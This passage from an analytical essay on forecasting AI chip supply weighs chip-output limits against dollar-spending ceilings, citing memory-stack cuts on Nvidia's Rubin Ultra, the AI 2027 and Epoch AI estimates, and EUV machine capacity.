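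Designers can also use less of a scarce part. ITHome reports that Nvidia is considering 8 layers of memory instead of 12 in each stack on its future Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, and the same supply of DRAM could in theory serve 50 percent more chips. A projection in H100e would include the full gain, but a chip with less memory is worse at running large models.

### A limit on chips or a limit on dollars?

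In the first year, a limit on chip output is a better way to set the world total than a dollar ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling world spending adds only 12 percent to output, and forecasts of chip output have larger errors than that. The AI 2027 forecast for 2025, for example, was about 15 percent below Epoch AI's later estimate. A dollar ceiling therefore adds almost nothing to a good forecast of what factories can make. The modeller can take world output from the forecast and give the state a share of the chips equal to its share of world spending.

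CNAS treats the allocation of chips as zero-sum, so that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. That is close to right for a single year but less accurate over longer periods, because today's sales also fund new factories.

For the second and third years, a model needs both limits. It can start from the chip forecast, which already includes the factories that private spending has funded, and raise it by as much as the extra spending allows at an elasticity of about 1. The AI 2027 forecast puts 2027 production at 60 million H100e. That would rise to 83 million if a state added 3 percent of GDP to $1 trillion of other spending and suppliers had at least a year's notice. Power has to be checked separately.

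After that, the dollar limit usually becomes the useful one, because the number of factories built depends on how much buyers are willing to pay, unless the ceiling would buy more chips than the EUV machines can make. At today's $50 billion per gigawatt, Davidson's ceiling of about $10 trillion a year would buy 200 GW of chips a year, which would occupy every EUV machine that Dylan Patel expects to exist in 2030. The recommended AI investment today in Epoch AI's GATE model is $25 trillion, a result Epoch AI itself calls dubious. That would buy 500 GW of chips, while the machines now in place could make about 80 GW a year if they made nothing else.

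A chip limit should also be used for a state that takes chips by priority order, whatever the year, because its budget no longer determines how many it gets. In a slump, a dollar limit works even in the first year, because idle factories can fill new orders at close to the old price. Falling memory prices and shorter waiting times would be signs of a slump. A modeller who sees them should stop relying on a chip limit, since spending would then limit production.
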